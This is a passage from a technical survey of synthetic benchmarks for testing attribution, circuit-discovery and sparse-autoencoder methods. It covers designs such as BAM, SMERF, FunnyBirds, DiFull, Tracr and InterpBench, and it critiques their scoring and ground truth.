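Chance is 10%. Each network fails without its own cue and does slightly better when the other part of the image is missing.

Even with this evidence, Yang and Kim don't claim to know how much attribution each pixel deserves. They also couldn't simply reward low attribution on the dog in the scene network, because a map of zeros would win. They compare attributions instead. If $G(f)$ is the average attribution inside the object for network $f$, the model contrast score is

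$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

Another test uses only the scene network and measures how often a region gets less attribution when it contains the pasted object than the original scenery. For a further test, Yang and Kim optimized a dog so that adding it to an image leaves the network's outputs almost unchanged. They then count how often the attribution in that region stays within 10% of its value before the dog was added.

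Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the attribution maps, just behind TCAV, which gives one score for a whole concept instead of a map. Guided Backpropagation showed the dog's edges whether or not the dog mattered, much as it had when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights. Plain gradients had low contrast but did well on the other two tests, so the ranking of methods depends on the test. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients wrongly highlighted the optimized dog in over 80% of images.

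Yang and Kim also varied how useful the dog was. They trained ten scene networks, with dogs in one scene class for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forests always had dogs. Removing the dogs lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points when up to six classes had them, and by at most two points when seven or more did. Because almost all of the change comes between six and seven classes, a correlation between a method's attributions and the accuracy drop mainly shows that the method can separate those two groups of networks. The design also has a weakness. Even when only bamboo forests had dogs, the network recognized 78% of the forests with the dogs removed, so the dog was useful but not essential, and nobody can say what share of the attribution it should have received.

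### Making the original features useless

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network may ignore a cue if other features predict the label equally well. They tested this on an earlier benchmark in which dogs and birds always had different backgrounds and the supposedly correct map highlighted only the background. A network trained on those images was accurate both when shown only the backgrounds and when shown only the animals.

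To break the original correlations, Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. A network that uses only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% when $r = 0.5$. They next altered the photographs whose new label was positive, using a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. A network that clearly exceeds the limit must be using the alteration. With $r = 0.5$ and a test set of 200 photographs, the chance of reaching 95% accuracy by luck is below one in $10^{43}$.

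Defining the correct region also takes care, because a network can use the absence of a cue. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network could classify an image as negative because the top edge is empty, and a map that highlights the empty edge would be right. Zhou and colleagues therefore include in the correct region every area that any of the alterations could have changed.

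They trained 100 networks with $r = 0.5$, of which 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all the attribution for those 70 should lie in the altered region, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by combining many partial versions of the image, did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of its attribution there on average, compared with 40% for a uniform map. Methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the evidence. In most cases, attribution to the altered region did not clearly rise during training, although the networks could only have become more accurate by relying on it more.

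For $r$ above 0.5, the bird itself keeps some predictive value and no single division of credit is correct. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, still give a lower limit. Suppose the network is perfect, so the alteration alone gives an accuracy of 1, the bird alone gives at most $r$, and guessing gives 0.5. The alteration's share of the credit is then at least

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0.5)+(1-r)\big]}{1-0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

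At $r = 0.7$ this is 80%. SHAP's attributions declined as expected for watermarks but not for the other alterations. This mismatch is weaker evidence against SHAP than the result at $r = 0.5$, because the limit applies to the network's accuracy, while SHAP divides up the network's output.

Zhou and colleagues used the same design on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network with over 97% accuracy gave the articles 8.6% of its attention weights, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Researchers have often interpreted attention weights as attributions, but in this network each word's representation also contained information from the words around it, so attention to a neighbouring noun might have carried information about the article.

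### One letter, two boxes and seven rules

Each network so far has needed only one region of the image. Kim and colleagues designed SMERF to test methods on networks that combine several regions, like the one in their baseball-bat example. The images are 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects placed randomly on a black background: a letter, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 12 kinds of image. Kim and colleagues trained networks on seven labelling rules. A label that depends on a box is positive if the box is present, and one that depends on the letter is positive if the letter is B.

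| What the label depends on | Kinds of image used |
|---|---|
| The large box | 12 |
| The letter | 8 |
| Both boxes, which must both be present | 12 |
| The large box if the small box is present, otherwise the letter | 10 |
| The small box if the large box is present, otherwise the letter | 10 |
| The letter if the small box is present, otherwise the large box | 10 |
| The letter if the large box is present, otherwise the small box | 10 |

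Some rules use fewer kinds because they give no label when the letter they need is missing.

Under the rule "positive only if both boxes are present", three kinds of image are positive (both boxes alone, with an A, or with a B) and the other nine are negative. Kim and colleagues trained the network on 6,000 images of each positive kind and 2,000 of each negative kind to balance the labels, then tested it on new images of every kind. Accuracy was 96.8% and 97.6% on the two kinds that combine both boxes with a letter, and 100% on the other ten. The network therefore follows the rule closely, though the letter seems to interfere slightly. A correct map for a positive image highlights the two boxes and not any letter.

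The boxes cover 100 and 16 pixels, so SMERF takes the map's 116 highest-valued pixels and compares them with the 116 pixels in the boxes. An IoU above 0.5 requires an overlap of at least 78 pixels. A map that covers the large box and 16 stray pixels scores 100/132 = 0.76 and passes, although it misses the small box. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the combination. Failing is more serious, because the map must have missed at least a third of the boxes' combined area.

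Kim and colleagues tested ten methods. When one region mattered, most did reasonably well on average. Under the complex rules, none reached an average IoU of 0.5. Scores for relevance mass were slightly better, and Integrated Gradients, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and DeepLIFT (which traces differences from a reference input back through the network) narrowly reached 0.5 on average. But only one combination of method and complex rule, a version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation on the both-boxes rule, had a relevance mass above 0.5 for every kind of image tested.

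Under one conditional rule, the small box matters if the large box is present, and the letter matters otherwise. For an image with the large box and a B but no small box, the correct map highlights the large box and ignores the letter. Thirteen of the 15 versions of the methods had their lowest relevance mass on this kind of image, and most of them put more weight on the letter than on the large box. Highlighting the letter is wrong even if some attribution to the black background is arguably fair, since the small box's absence is also evidence and the box could have been anywhere. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user couldn't have told from its maps which rule a network followed.

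### From black backgrounds to photographs

Kim and colleagues then replaced the black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums, keeping the objects and rules the same. This gives direct evidence on whether results from synthetic images transfer to natural ones. Complex rules were again harder than simple ones, but scores were generally worse than on black backgrounds. In the worst kind of image for each method, relevance mass was far below 0.5 even under the simple rules. Kim and colleagues regard scores on black backgrounds as a rough upper limit for more realistic images.

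The result supports using synthetic tests to reject methods, but not to approve them for natural images. Some of the drop may come from how the score is calculated. The two boxes cover only 2.8% of the image, so if background pixels received 3% as much attribution as box pixels on average, half of the total would lie outside the boxes. Because the cues were still white boxes and letters, the experiment tests the effect of a cluttered background, not of natural-looking cues.

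Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted cues in networks that classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They pasted small pictures into a few training images and changed the labels, so that the networks would, for example, classify any photograph with a smiley face pasted on it as "bullfrog". Such a planted cue is called a trojan, and the pasted picture is its trigger. Adding one of the four triggers to new photographs produced the intended wrong answer 92% to 98% of the time. This direct intervention is much clearer evidence that the network relies on the trigger than high accuracy would be.

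Casper and colleagues then gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a trigger and measured how well each map correlated with the area the trigger covered. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector. This is discouraging because the test was easy: the trigger was in the image and strongly affected the prediction, whereas someone looking for an unknown flaw might have no image that shows it. However, the triggers' success rates don't establish exactly which area a correct map should highlight. A network might recognize the smiley by its eyes alone, and two of the four triggers worked only on one class of photograph. The green star made the network classify wallets as orangutans, so a correct map for that image might also include the wallet.

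### Removing parts that the network has learned to do without

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoid the need to fill in deleted image regions by using computer-generated birds with five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The available shapes and colours allow 2,592 combinations, 50 of which serve as species. For half of the training images, the researchers removed a random number of parts and counted every species that matched the remaining parts as correct. The training images therefore already include birds with missing parts, such as a bird without a beak.

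Hesse and colleagues remove each part, render the image again and record how far the score for the species falls, so they don't need to assume which parts a network uses. They also remove background objects one at a time. In all but one of the networks, at least 99% of these removals lowered the score by less than 5%, so those networks rely very little on individual background objects.

To score a map, they add up its values within each part and compute the rank correlation $\rho$ between these sums and the measured drops. The published score is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar\rho$, so 0.5 means no correlation on average. The results below, for three image classifiers, are converted back to the average correlation $\bar\rho$. RISE covers random parts of the image to find which ones matter, and Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient.

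| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

These correlations are low, even though some of the maps picked out the right parts. For ResNet-50, keeping only the parts that Integrated Gradients marked as important preserved the prediction 94% of the time, so the method could find a sufficient set of parts but ranked them poorly. The network matters as much as the method, since Grad-CAM's correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.10 between two classifiers that are both at least 99% accurate.

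But removing one part at a time can understate a part's importance. Zhou and colleagues point out that if either of two features is enough for the network to make its prediction, removing one changes nothing. That may happen here, because the 50 species use only 2% of the possible combinations of parts, so a few parts will often identify a bird. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test treats parts as if the network processed each one separately.

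The same researchers, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, later adapted the idea to natural images in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They trained a network on photographs with one patch deleted, so that images with a missing patch resemble its training data, and then compared attributions with the drop in the network's output from deleting each patch. As with the artificial birds, the best performers include networks designed to be explainable, and ignoring the sign of an attribution makes the results worse. This is encouraging evidence that broad comparisons transfer from artificial to natural images, although it doesn't validate any single attribution map.

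### Using a known cue to test the scores

Ordinary photographs have no planted cue, so researchers who work with them must choose among scores that don't need one. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic images to compare those scores. CAM stands for class activation map, a family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. The dataset, released in May 2026, has six classes of shape (filled or empty circles, squares and triangles) placed on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All classes share the same backgrounds, and the test backgrounds don't appear in training. The four networks trained on these images reached about 99% accuracy, which must come from the shapes because the backgrounds carry no information about the class.

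Domeniconi and colleagues ran ten attribution methods and measured each map's cosine similarity to the mask of the shape. They tested which scores correlated with that similarity. The widely used Average Drop had the lowest correlation. It multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the network's confidence falls. A map that keeps the whole image visible causes no fall, so it gets a perfect score. On ImageNet photographs, a map with the value 0.5 at nearly every pixel did about as well as real attribution methods.

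ROAD, a deletion test that compares removing the most relevant pixels with removing the least relevant ones, was more reliable. The researchers combined it with two other measures into a new score, ARCC, which correlated best with the masks. One of those two measures gives higher scores to maps with little total activity, and many of the shapes are small, so this dataset may favour ARCC. On FunnyBirds, where the reference score comes from removing parts, ARCC and ROAD were about equally good. Average Drop was the worst on both datasets, and their quite different designs make that conclusion stronger.

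### Where the benchmarks agree

In *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (February 2026), Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart reviewed 16 image benchmarks with synthetic ground truth, including BAM, SMERF and FunnyBirds. They found that the benchmarks disagree on the best method but that some methods never come first, and they suggest that these may be unreliable. This is weak evidence on its own, because the benchmarks cover 32 methods between them, and if each had a single winner, at least half of the methods would never come first.

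Guided Backpropagation did badly in BAM, SMERF and the earlier tests with random weights. Plain gradients did well on two of BAM's tests and badly in SMERF, but the two benchmarks measure different things. BAM's tests measure whether attribution changes appropriately within a region. A noisy map can pass them even if most of its attribution falls outside the cue, which SMERF penalizes.

How well Grad-CAM performs can depend heavily on the size of the cue. On ResNet-50, it had clearly higher contrast than Integrated Gradients in BAM, but a lower overall score in FunnyBirds (0.69 against 0.81). BAM's objects are a third to a half the size of the scene, while the bird parts in FunnyBirds are small. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's localize these parts poorly. Good results on a benchmark with large cues are therefore weak evidence that a method can find small lesions.

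### What high accuracy leaves open

In all these designs, a network can be accurate without using the cue as intended. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images whose intended cue was objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but used only the objects at the edge. If part of a cue is enough to predict every label, training does not require the network to use the rest. Similarly, a network might recognize squares by their corners alone.

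When a network uses only part of a cue, some scores penalize a faithful map more than others. Suppose a network recognizes a 10-by-10 square by its four corners, each 2 by 2 pixels. A faithful map highlights those 16 pixels. Its relevance mass is 1, but its IoU with the square is only 0.16 and its cosine similarity 0.4, while a map that fills the whole square scores 1 on all three. Zhou and colleagues measure only the share of attribution inside the altered region, so their results are fairly safe from this problem. SMERF's IoU results and the similarities that Domeniconi and colleagues use are more vulnerable to it.

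Reliance on something outside the cue causes the opposite error, because a faithful map then loses relevance mass for showing it. Accuracy alone can't exclude this either. A network may be slightly influenced by the background and still answer correctly nearly every time. Several checks narrow the gap, and each covers something different:

| Check | What a successful result establishes |
|---|---|
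| Remove the cue, and accuracy falls to chance | The network can't manage without the cue |
| Keep only the cue, and accuracy holds | The cue is enough |
| Randomize the original labels before adding the cue | High accuracy must come from the cue |
| Change everything else, and the output stays the same | The network doesn't rely on other features |
| Remove pieces of the cue separately, and the output changes each time | Every piece matters |

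Claims about a whole mask require the last two checks. Measuring the output is also better than counting correct answers, since a feature can change a network's confidence without changing its answer. FunnyBirds comes closest to this standard for whole parts, but it can't show which pixels of a beak matter. Testing every pixel and every combination of pixels isn't feasible in a trained network of any size. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand instead of training it, so that every pixel of the cue affects the output equally.

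## Networks with a mechanism built into their weights

Researchers who set a network's connections or weights directly don't have to use its accuracy to infer what it relies on. Their designs differ in how much of the mechanism they fix, from cutting a few connections in an ordinary trained network to writing out every weight.

### Cutting part of the image off from the output

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) starts from an existing test called the Grid Pointing Game, which arranges photographs of different classes in a grid and uses an attribution method to explain the network's output for one of the classes. The score is relevance mass accuracy, computed here as the share of positive attribution that falls inside that class's photograph. A uniform map scores 0.25 on a 2-by-2 grid.

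The test has the same weakness as object masks, because the network processes the whole grid and may use any part of it. In one grid with two breeds of dog, covering the second dog changed the score for the first, probably because the breeds share low-level features, so a map that marks both dogs might be correct.

Rao and colleagues remove this possibility in a version called DiFull, which passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives it its own classifier. The output for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three, so any attribution to them is an error, whatever the network has learned. To make such errors more likely, the bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one.

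Gradient methods score almost perfectly on DiFull, for a simple reason. If the output $S$ is a function of photograph $x_1$ alone, then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_3} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_4} = 0$$

and a method that builds its map from gradients gives those photographs nothing. On the connected grid, the same methods put positive attribution almost as often outside the right photograph as inside it. Even Guided Backpropagation does almost perfectly on DiFull, although Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps barely depend on the network's weights. For gradient methods, a high DiFull score therefore confirms little more than a rule of calculus. Rao and colleagues also acknowledge that the test can't judge attributions inside the right photograph. Random values there, with zeros elsewhere, would get a perfect score.

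DiFull is more informative about Grad-CAM, which wrongly attributes an output to regions that don't affect it. Suppose one channel responds to beagles and has an activation of 1 over both beagles, in the top-left and bottom-right quarters. The gradient of the top-left output is 1 in the top-left quarter and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages these gradients into a single weight of 0.25 and multiplies the whole activation map by it. Both beagles get 0.25, so half of the attribution falls on the wrong beagle. Layer-CAM avoids this error by weighting each position by its own gradient.

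Rao and colleagues also found that much of Grad-CAM's advantage on the connected grid arises because it usually explains only the last part of a network, while gradient methods explain all of it, which is harder. When they applied Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient to the last convolutional layer too, both localized about as well as Grad-CAM.

### Setting every weight by hand

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built a convolutional classifier without training. Its input images are 3-by-3 grids of cells, each of which can hold a small pattern. The early layers detect patterns, and the later ones combine the detections using logical operations. Activations are clipped to between 0 and 1, so $A + B - 1$ computes "A and B", $A + B$ computes "A or B", and $1 - A$ computes "not A". Two classes each require the pattern in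 one particular cell. Of the other three, one requires it in both of two cells, one in exactly one of two cells, and one in none of four cells.

The later Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, which they presented at a conference in August 2026, extend the approach to vision transformers. They report four findings:

- Attribution maps are not equally faithful for pixels that count toward a class and pixels that count against it.
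- Maps highlight every instance of a concept even when only some instances contribute to the output.
- Methods incorrectly explain non-linear relationships between input and output.
- Methods do not show that an image belongs to a class because a feature is absent.

The 2023 study by Brandt and colleagues, which covers only the convolutional network, gives examples of all four. Guided Backpropagation had a precision of 0.70 for pixels that raised the class score and 0.44 for pixels that lowered it. Grad-CAM highlighted the pattern in every cell, although the later layers used only particular cells. This error is well established, because DiFull also exposed it in networks trained on photographs and it follows from Grad-CAM's formula.

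For the class with the pattern in exactly one of two cells, a map must show both the pattern and the cell that must stay empty. Only three of 14 methods did this, and only partly. None fully explained the class defined by four empty cells. When those cells are empty, the pattern detectors are off, and a ReLU that is off passes no gradient back to the pixels. A zero gradient means only that a *small* change to a pixel has no effect, whereas drawing the missing pattern into an empty cell would change the class. Zero is the right answer in DiFull because no change of any size has an effect there.

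The known mechanism also shows a problem with deletion scores. RISE tied for the best deletion score (0.13) and had one of the best insertion scores (0.94), but only about 20% of its top-ranked pixels had influenced the output, the lowest share of any method. All 14 deletion scores lay between 0.13 and 0.18, so deletion barely distinguished good maps from bad ones.

### Dividing the credit

Even with every weight known, somebody has to decide how much credit each input deserves. Brandt and colleagues trace influence backwards from the output. An "and" passes its full influence to both inputs, while an "or" divides it between the inputs that are on. Other rules are just as defensible. If A and B are both on and the output is 1, three rules give these credits:

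| | Output lost when one input is removed | Shapley values | Brandt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 each | ½ each | 1 each |
| A or B | 0 each | ½ each | ½ each |

The rule used to build the answer key can favour a method. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient had the best overall scores (0.94 and 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.46 for Grad-CAM), but part of their success probably comes from how the key was built. For patterns that count toward the class, the key multiplies the detector's weights by the pixel values, which is close to what Input×Gradient computes.

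*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by testing one behaviour at a time, as unit tests do in software. Most of its handmade networks take a few numbers as input instead of an image.

| Behaviour | Example | What a good attribution does |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | A fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative | Reveals the conflict between the two features |
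| Meaningful zero | A heart rate of 0 | Gives credit to a feature whose value is 0 |
| Interaction | Salary affects a credit score differently for old and young people | Reflects the weight that applies to this person |
| Irrelevance | A feature adds the same amount to every class's score | Gives that feature no credit |

Some failures are predictable from a method's formula. Input×Gradient must fail on the heart rate, because anything multiplied by 0 is 0. Other failures are bugs, and Lee and colleagues report that their tests revealed an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library. Although they know exactly what the network computes, they provide correct attributions only for simple cases such as "and" and "or", not for arbitrary logical formulas.

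### Compiling a program into a transformer

Credit matters less when researchers want to know which part of a network computes what. They ask this mostly about transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or letters, and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers process each position separately. Every layer adds its result to the residual stream.

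Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs use RASP, a language whose operations roughly match what transformer layers can do. One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives each position a 1 if its token is x and a 0 otherwise. This needs no other position, so it becomes an MLP layer.
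2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. This becomes the pattern of an attention layer.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages `is_x` over the selected positions. The same attention layer does this.

Tracr first determines which values each variable can take. It then builds an MLP or attention block for each operation, arranges the blocks in layers so that each value is computed before a later block uses it, and gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Here the stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the inputs, including the token and its position, and the last two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Attention and MLP layers must alternate, starting with attention, so the network has four layers, though the first and last do nothing.

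For the input "x a c x", the two working layers write these values:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP layer writes `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions that the second attention layer averages | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Second attention layer writes `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At "c", for example, the layer computes $(1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3$. Attention normally spreads its weight unevenly, so Tracr scales up the attention scores by a factor of 100. The three selected positions then each get almost exactly a third of the weight, and the rest get almost none.

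This network shows the exact difference between information that a probe can read and information that the network uses. A probe could tell "a" from "c" perfectly at every layer, because the input dimensions stay in the residual stream, but the program treats both letters as "not x". A probe could also detect "x" before the network has computed `is_x`. Just before the second attention layer, the stream contains two records of each "x", the original token and `is_x`. Of the two, only changing `is_x` at that point changes the output.

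### Training a network to follow a circuit

Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that compiled networks often have more layers than they need and unusually large embeddings.

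Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The x-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting network also reached almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled network used a separate dimension for each position. The program therefore no longer described exactly what the network did.

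Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, control the mechanism during training. They specify a circuit, meaning the parts of a network that carry out a task and the connections between them, and assign each step of a program to a part of a new transformer. They then train the transformer to match the program's output when values from a second input are swapped into matching parts of both. For example, suppose the main input is "x a c x" and the second is "a a x a". Replacing the program's `is_x` values with those from the second input gives 0, 0, 1, 0, so the output becomes 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. The transformer must give the same output when the activations of its matching MLP layer come from the second input.

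Training on these swaps alone is not enough, because parts outside the circuit may also influence the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a strictness loss. Let $P$ be the program, $N$ the transformer, and $y_b$ the correct output for main input $b$. The subscript $V \leftarrow s$ means that the value of $V$ comes from the second input $s$. Leaving out the weights on the terms, training minimizes

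$$\ell\big(P_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\, N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big) + \ell\big(y_b,\, N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big) + \ell\big(y_b,\, N(b)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs, $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the transformer assigned to the program's variable $V$, and $U$ is a part outside the circuit. The first term makes swaps inside the circuit have the same effect as in the program. The second keeps swaps outside the circuit from changing the output, and the third trains the transformer on the task.

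The benchmark has 86 networks. One implements a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found by hand in the language model GPT-2 small, and the others implement compiled programs. The 16 networks used in the main evaluation passed all swap tests on the validation data. In a separate check, swapping a part outside the circuit changed the output in at most 9% of cases, and usually in none.

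### How circuit-discovery methods scored

Gupta and colleagues then tested five methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC goes through the connections one at a time, intervenes on each, and drops those with little effect. The other four use gradients to save time. Each method is scored by AUC, which measures how well it ranks connections in the circuit above those outside it. The table compares ACDC with the other four on the 16 networks.

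| Compared with ACDC | How it works | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, by part | Learns which parts it can switch off | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, by connection | Learns which connections it can switch off | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | Averages gradients over several steps | 0.56 | 0.099 |

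The first result is new, because an earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, couldn't show whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better. Those circuits are also a doubtful standard, since Gupta and colleagues found that some parts of GPT-2 small outside the hand-found circuit affect the output more than some inside it.

The evidence that ACDC beats the connection-level version of subnetwork probing is weak, because the difference is tiny and the p-value comes from one of ten pairwise comparisons. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC. With only 16 networks, the safer conclusion is that the test found no clear difference between the two.

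Plain EAP's bad result may not carry over to ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap succeeded. Such small gradients could put EAP at a disadvantage.

### Realism against certainty

The InterpBench networks are much closer to ordinarily trained networks than compiled networks are, by two measures. The first is the KL divergence between the networks' weight distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. The second is how similarly accuracy changes as ACDC prunes more of each network.

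| Compared with ordinary training | KL divergence of weights | Correlation of accuracy under pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled with Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| InterpBench training | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| The same without the strictness loss | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The networks without the strictness loss don't reliably implement the circuit. They look slightly more natural, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to interpret. The KL figures come from a single task, and networks with similar weight distributions can have those weights arranged quite differently.

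This realism makes the mechanism less certain. In a compiled network, anyone can see from the weights that the first attention layer does nothing. In an InterpBench network, the evidence for the mechanism is that the swaps worked, and other interventions gave less clear results. When Gupta and colleagues set single parts outside the circuit to zero, some outputs changed a lot. When they replaced all the outside parts at once with their average activations, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the x-counting task, no output stayed within 0.05 of the original, and 84% stayed within 0.25, which is a large error for a fraction.

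Gupta and colleagues point out that such interventions can push any network into states it never normally reaches. But their original strictness loss swapped only one part outside the mechanism at a time, so other parts might have learned to act as backups. For the 69 networks they added later, they swapped many outside parts together to discourage this.

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits in their small networks won't give faithful results in leading language models. This is reasonable for methods that rely on direct interventions, since a small network with a single task should be easier to analyse. It is less convincing for EAP, whose failure may come from the unusually small gradients. Lindner and colleagues also note that some methods might depend on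 properties that real networks have and compiled ones lack. Because each network performs only one task, it has too few features for a useful test of SAEs. SynthSAEBench tests SAEs on synthetic activations instead.

### More than one correct explanation

Any benchmark with a single answer key assumes that other answers are wrong. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the logic gates that each unit might be computing and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

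A made-up unit shows how the number grows so quickly. Its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.4 when only B is on, 0.5 when only A is on, and 0.9 when both are on. To interpret it as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a threshold between "off" and "on":

| Threshold | The unit computes |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | A or B |
| 0.45 | A |
| 0.7 | A and B |

Three such units in a layer allow 27 combinations of gates. Part of the ambiguity comes from describing each unit as a yes-or-no gate. It might be better to describe the unit as a graded sum of its inputs, which all three gates would roughly approximate.

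The second experiment is harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues took two different algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where swapping activations had exactly the effects each algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. Gupta and colleagues use the same kind of swap test to confirm their circuits. A perfect result shows that the specified circuit fits the network, but it doesn't rule out a different circuit that fits equally well.

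The median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. In a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of matches, up to about four gates, so a network with many tasks might be less ambiguous. Nobody knows whether network size or the number of tasks has the larger effect in a language model.

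For InterpBench, the problem is probably smaller than it appears from these numbers. Its scores are about which attention heads and MLP layers belong to the circuit, and the strictness loss trains the network so that swaps in the others have almost no effect. The function of each part inside the circuit is more open to interpretation. Some disputes about function have a definite answer when the weights are set by hand. The network of Brandt and colleagues computes "exactly one" by combining "A or B" with "not both". A claim that one of its units computes "A without B" would be false, even if it led to correct predictions of every output.

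Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't help much, because in their experiments simplicity never singled out one explanation. Stricter criteria might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify each part it leaves out. Researchers could also accept several explanations, as long as each predicts what the network will do and how interventions will change it. A benchmark that did this would run the swap tests on any circuit that differs from its answer key before counting that circuit as an error.

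## Synthetic activations with known features

Testing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires many more known features than a compiled network contains. Some researchers therefore leave out the network and generate activations from a list of feature directions they chose. The SAE trains only on the activations, and the researchers then compare its dictionary with the list.

### Five features in two dimensions

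*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A small network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then restore them. When the features were rarely off, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon.

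Number the corners 1 to 5 in order, so that neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If only feature 1 is on, with strength 1, the dot product of the activations with each direction is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. This overlap is called interference. A ReLU with a threshold just above 0.31 removes it and leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both on, their directions add up to

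$$\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_3 = 0.62\,\mathbf{d}_2$$

Feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 would produce exactly the same activations, so no method can tell the two cases apart. But if features are rarely on, one active feature is much more likely than two, and the explanation with the fewest features will usually be right. SAEs rely on this by penalizing the number or total strength of active latents. Larger spaces also have less interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

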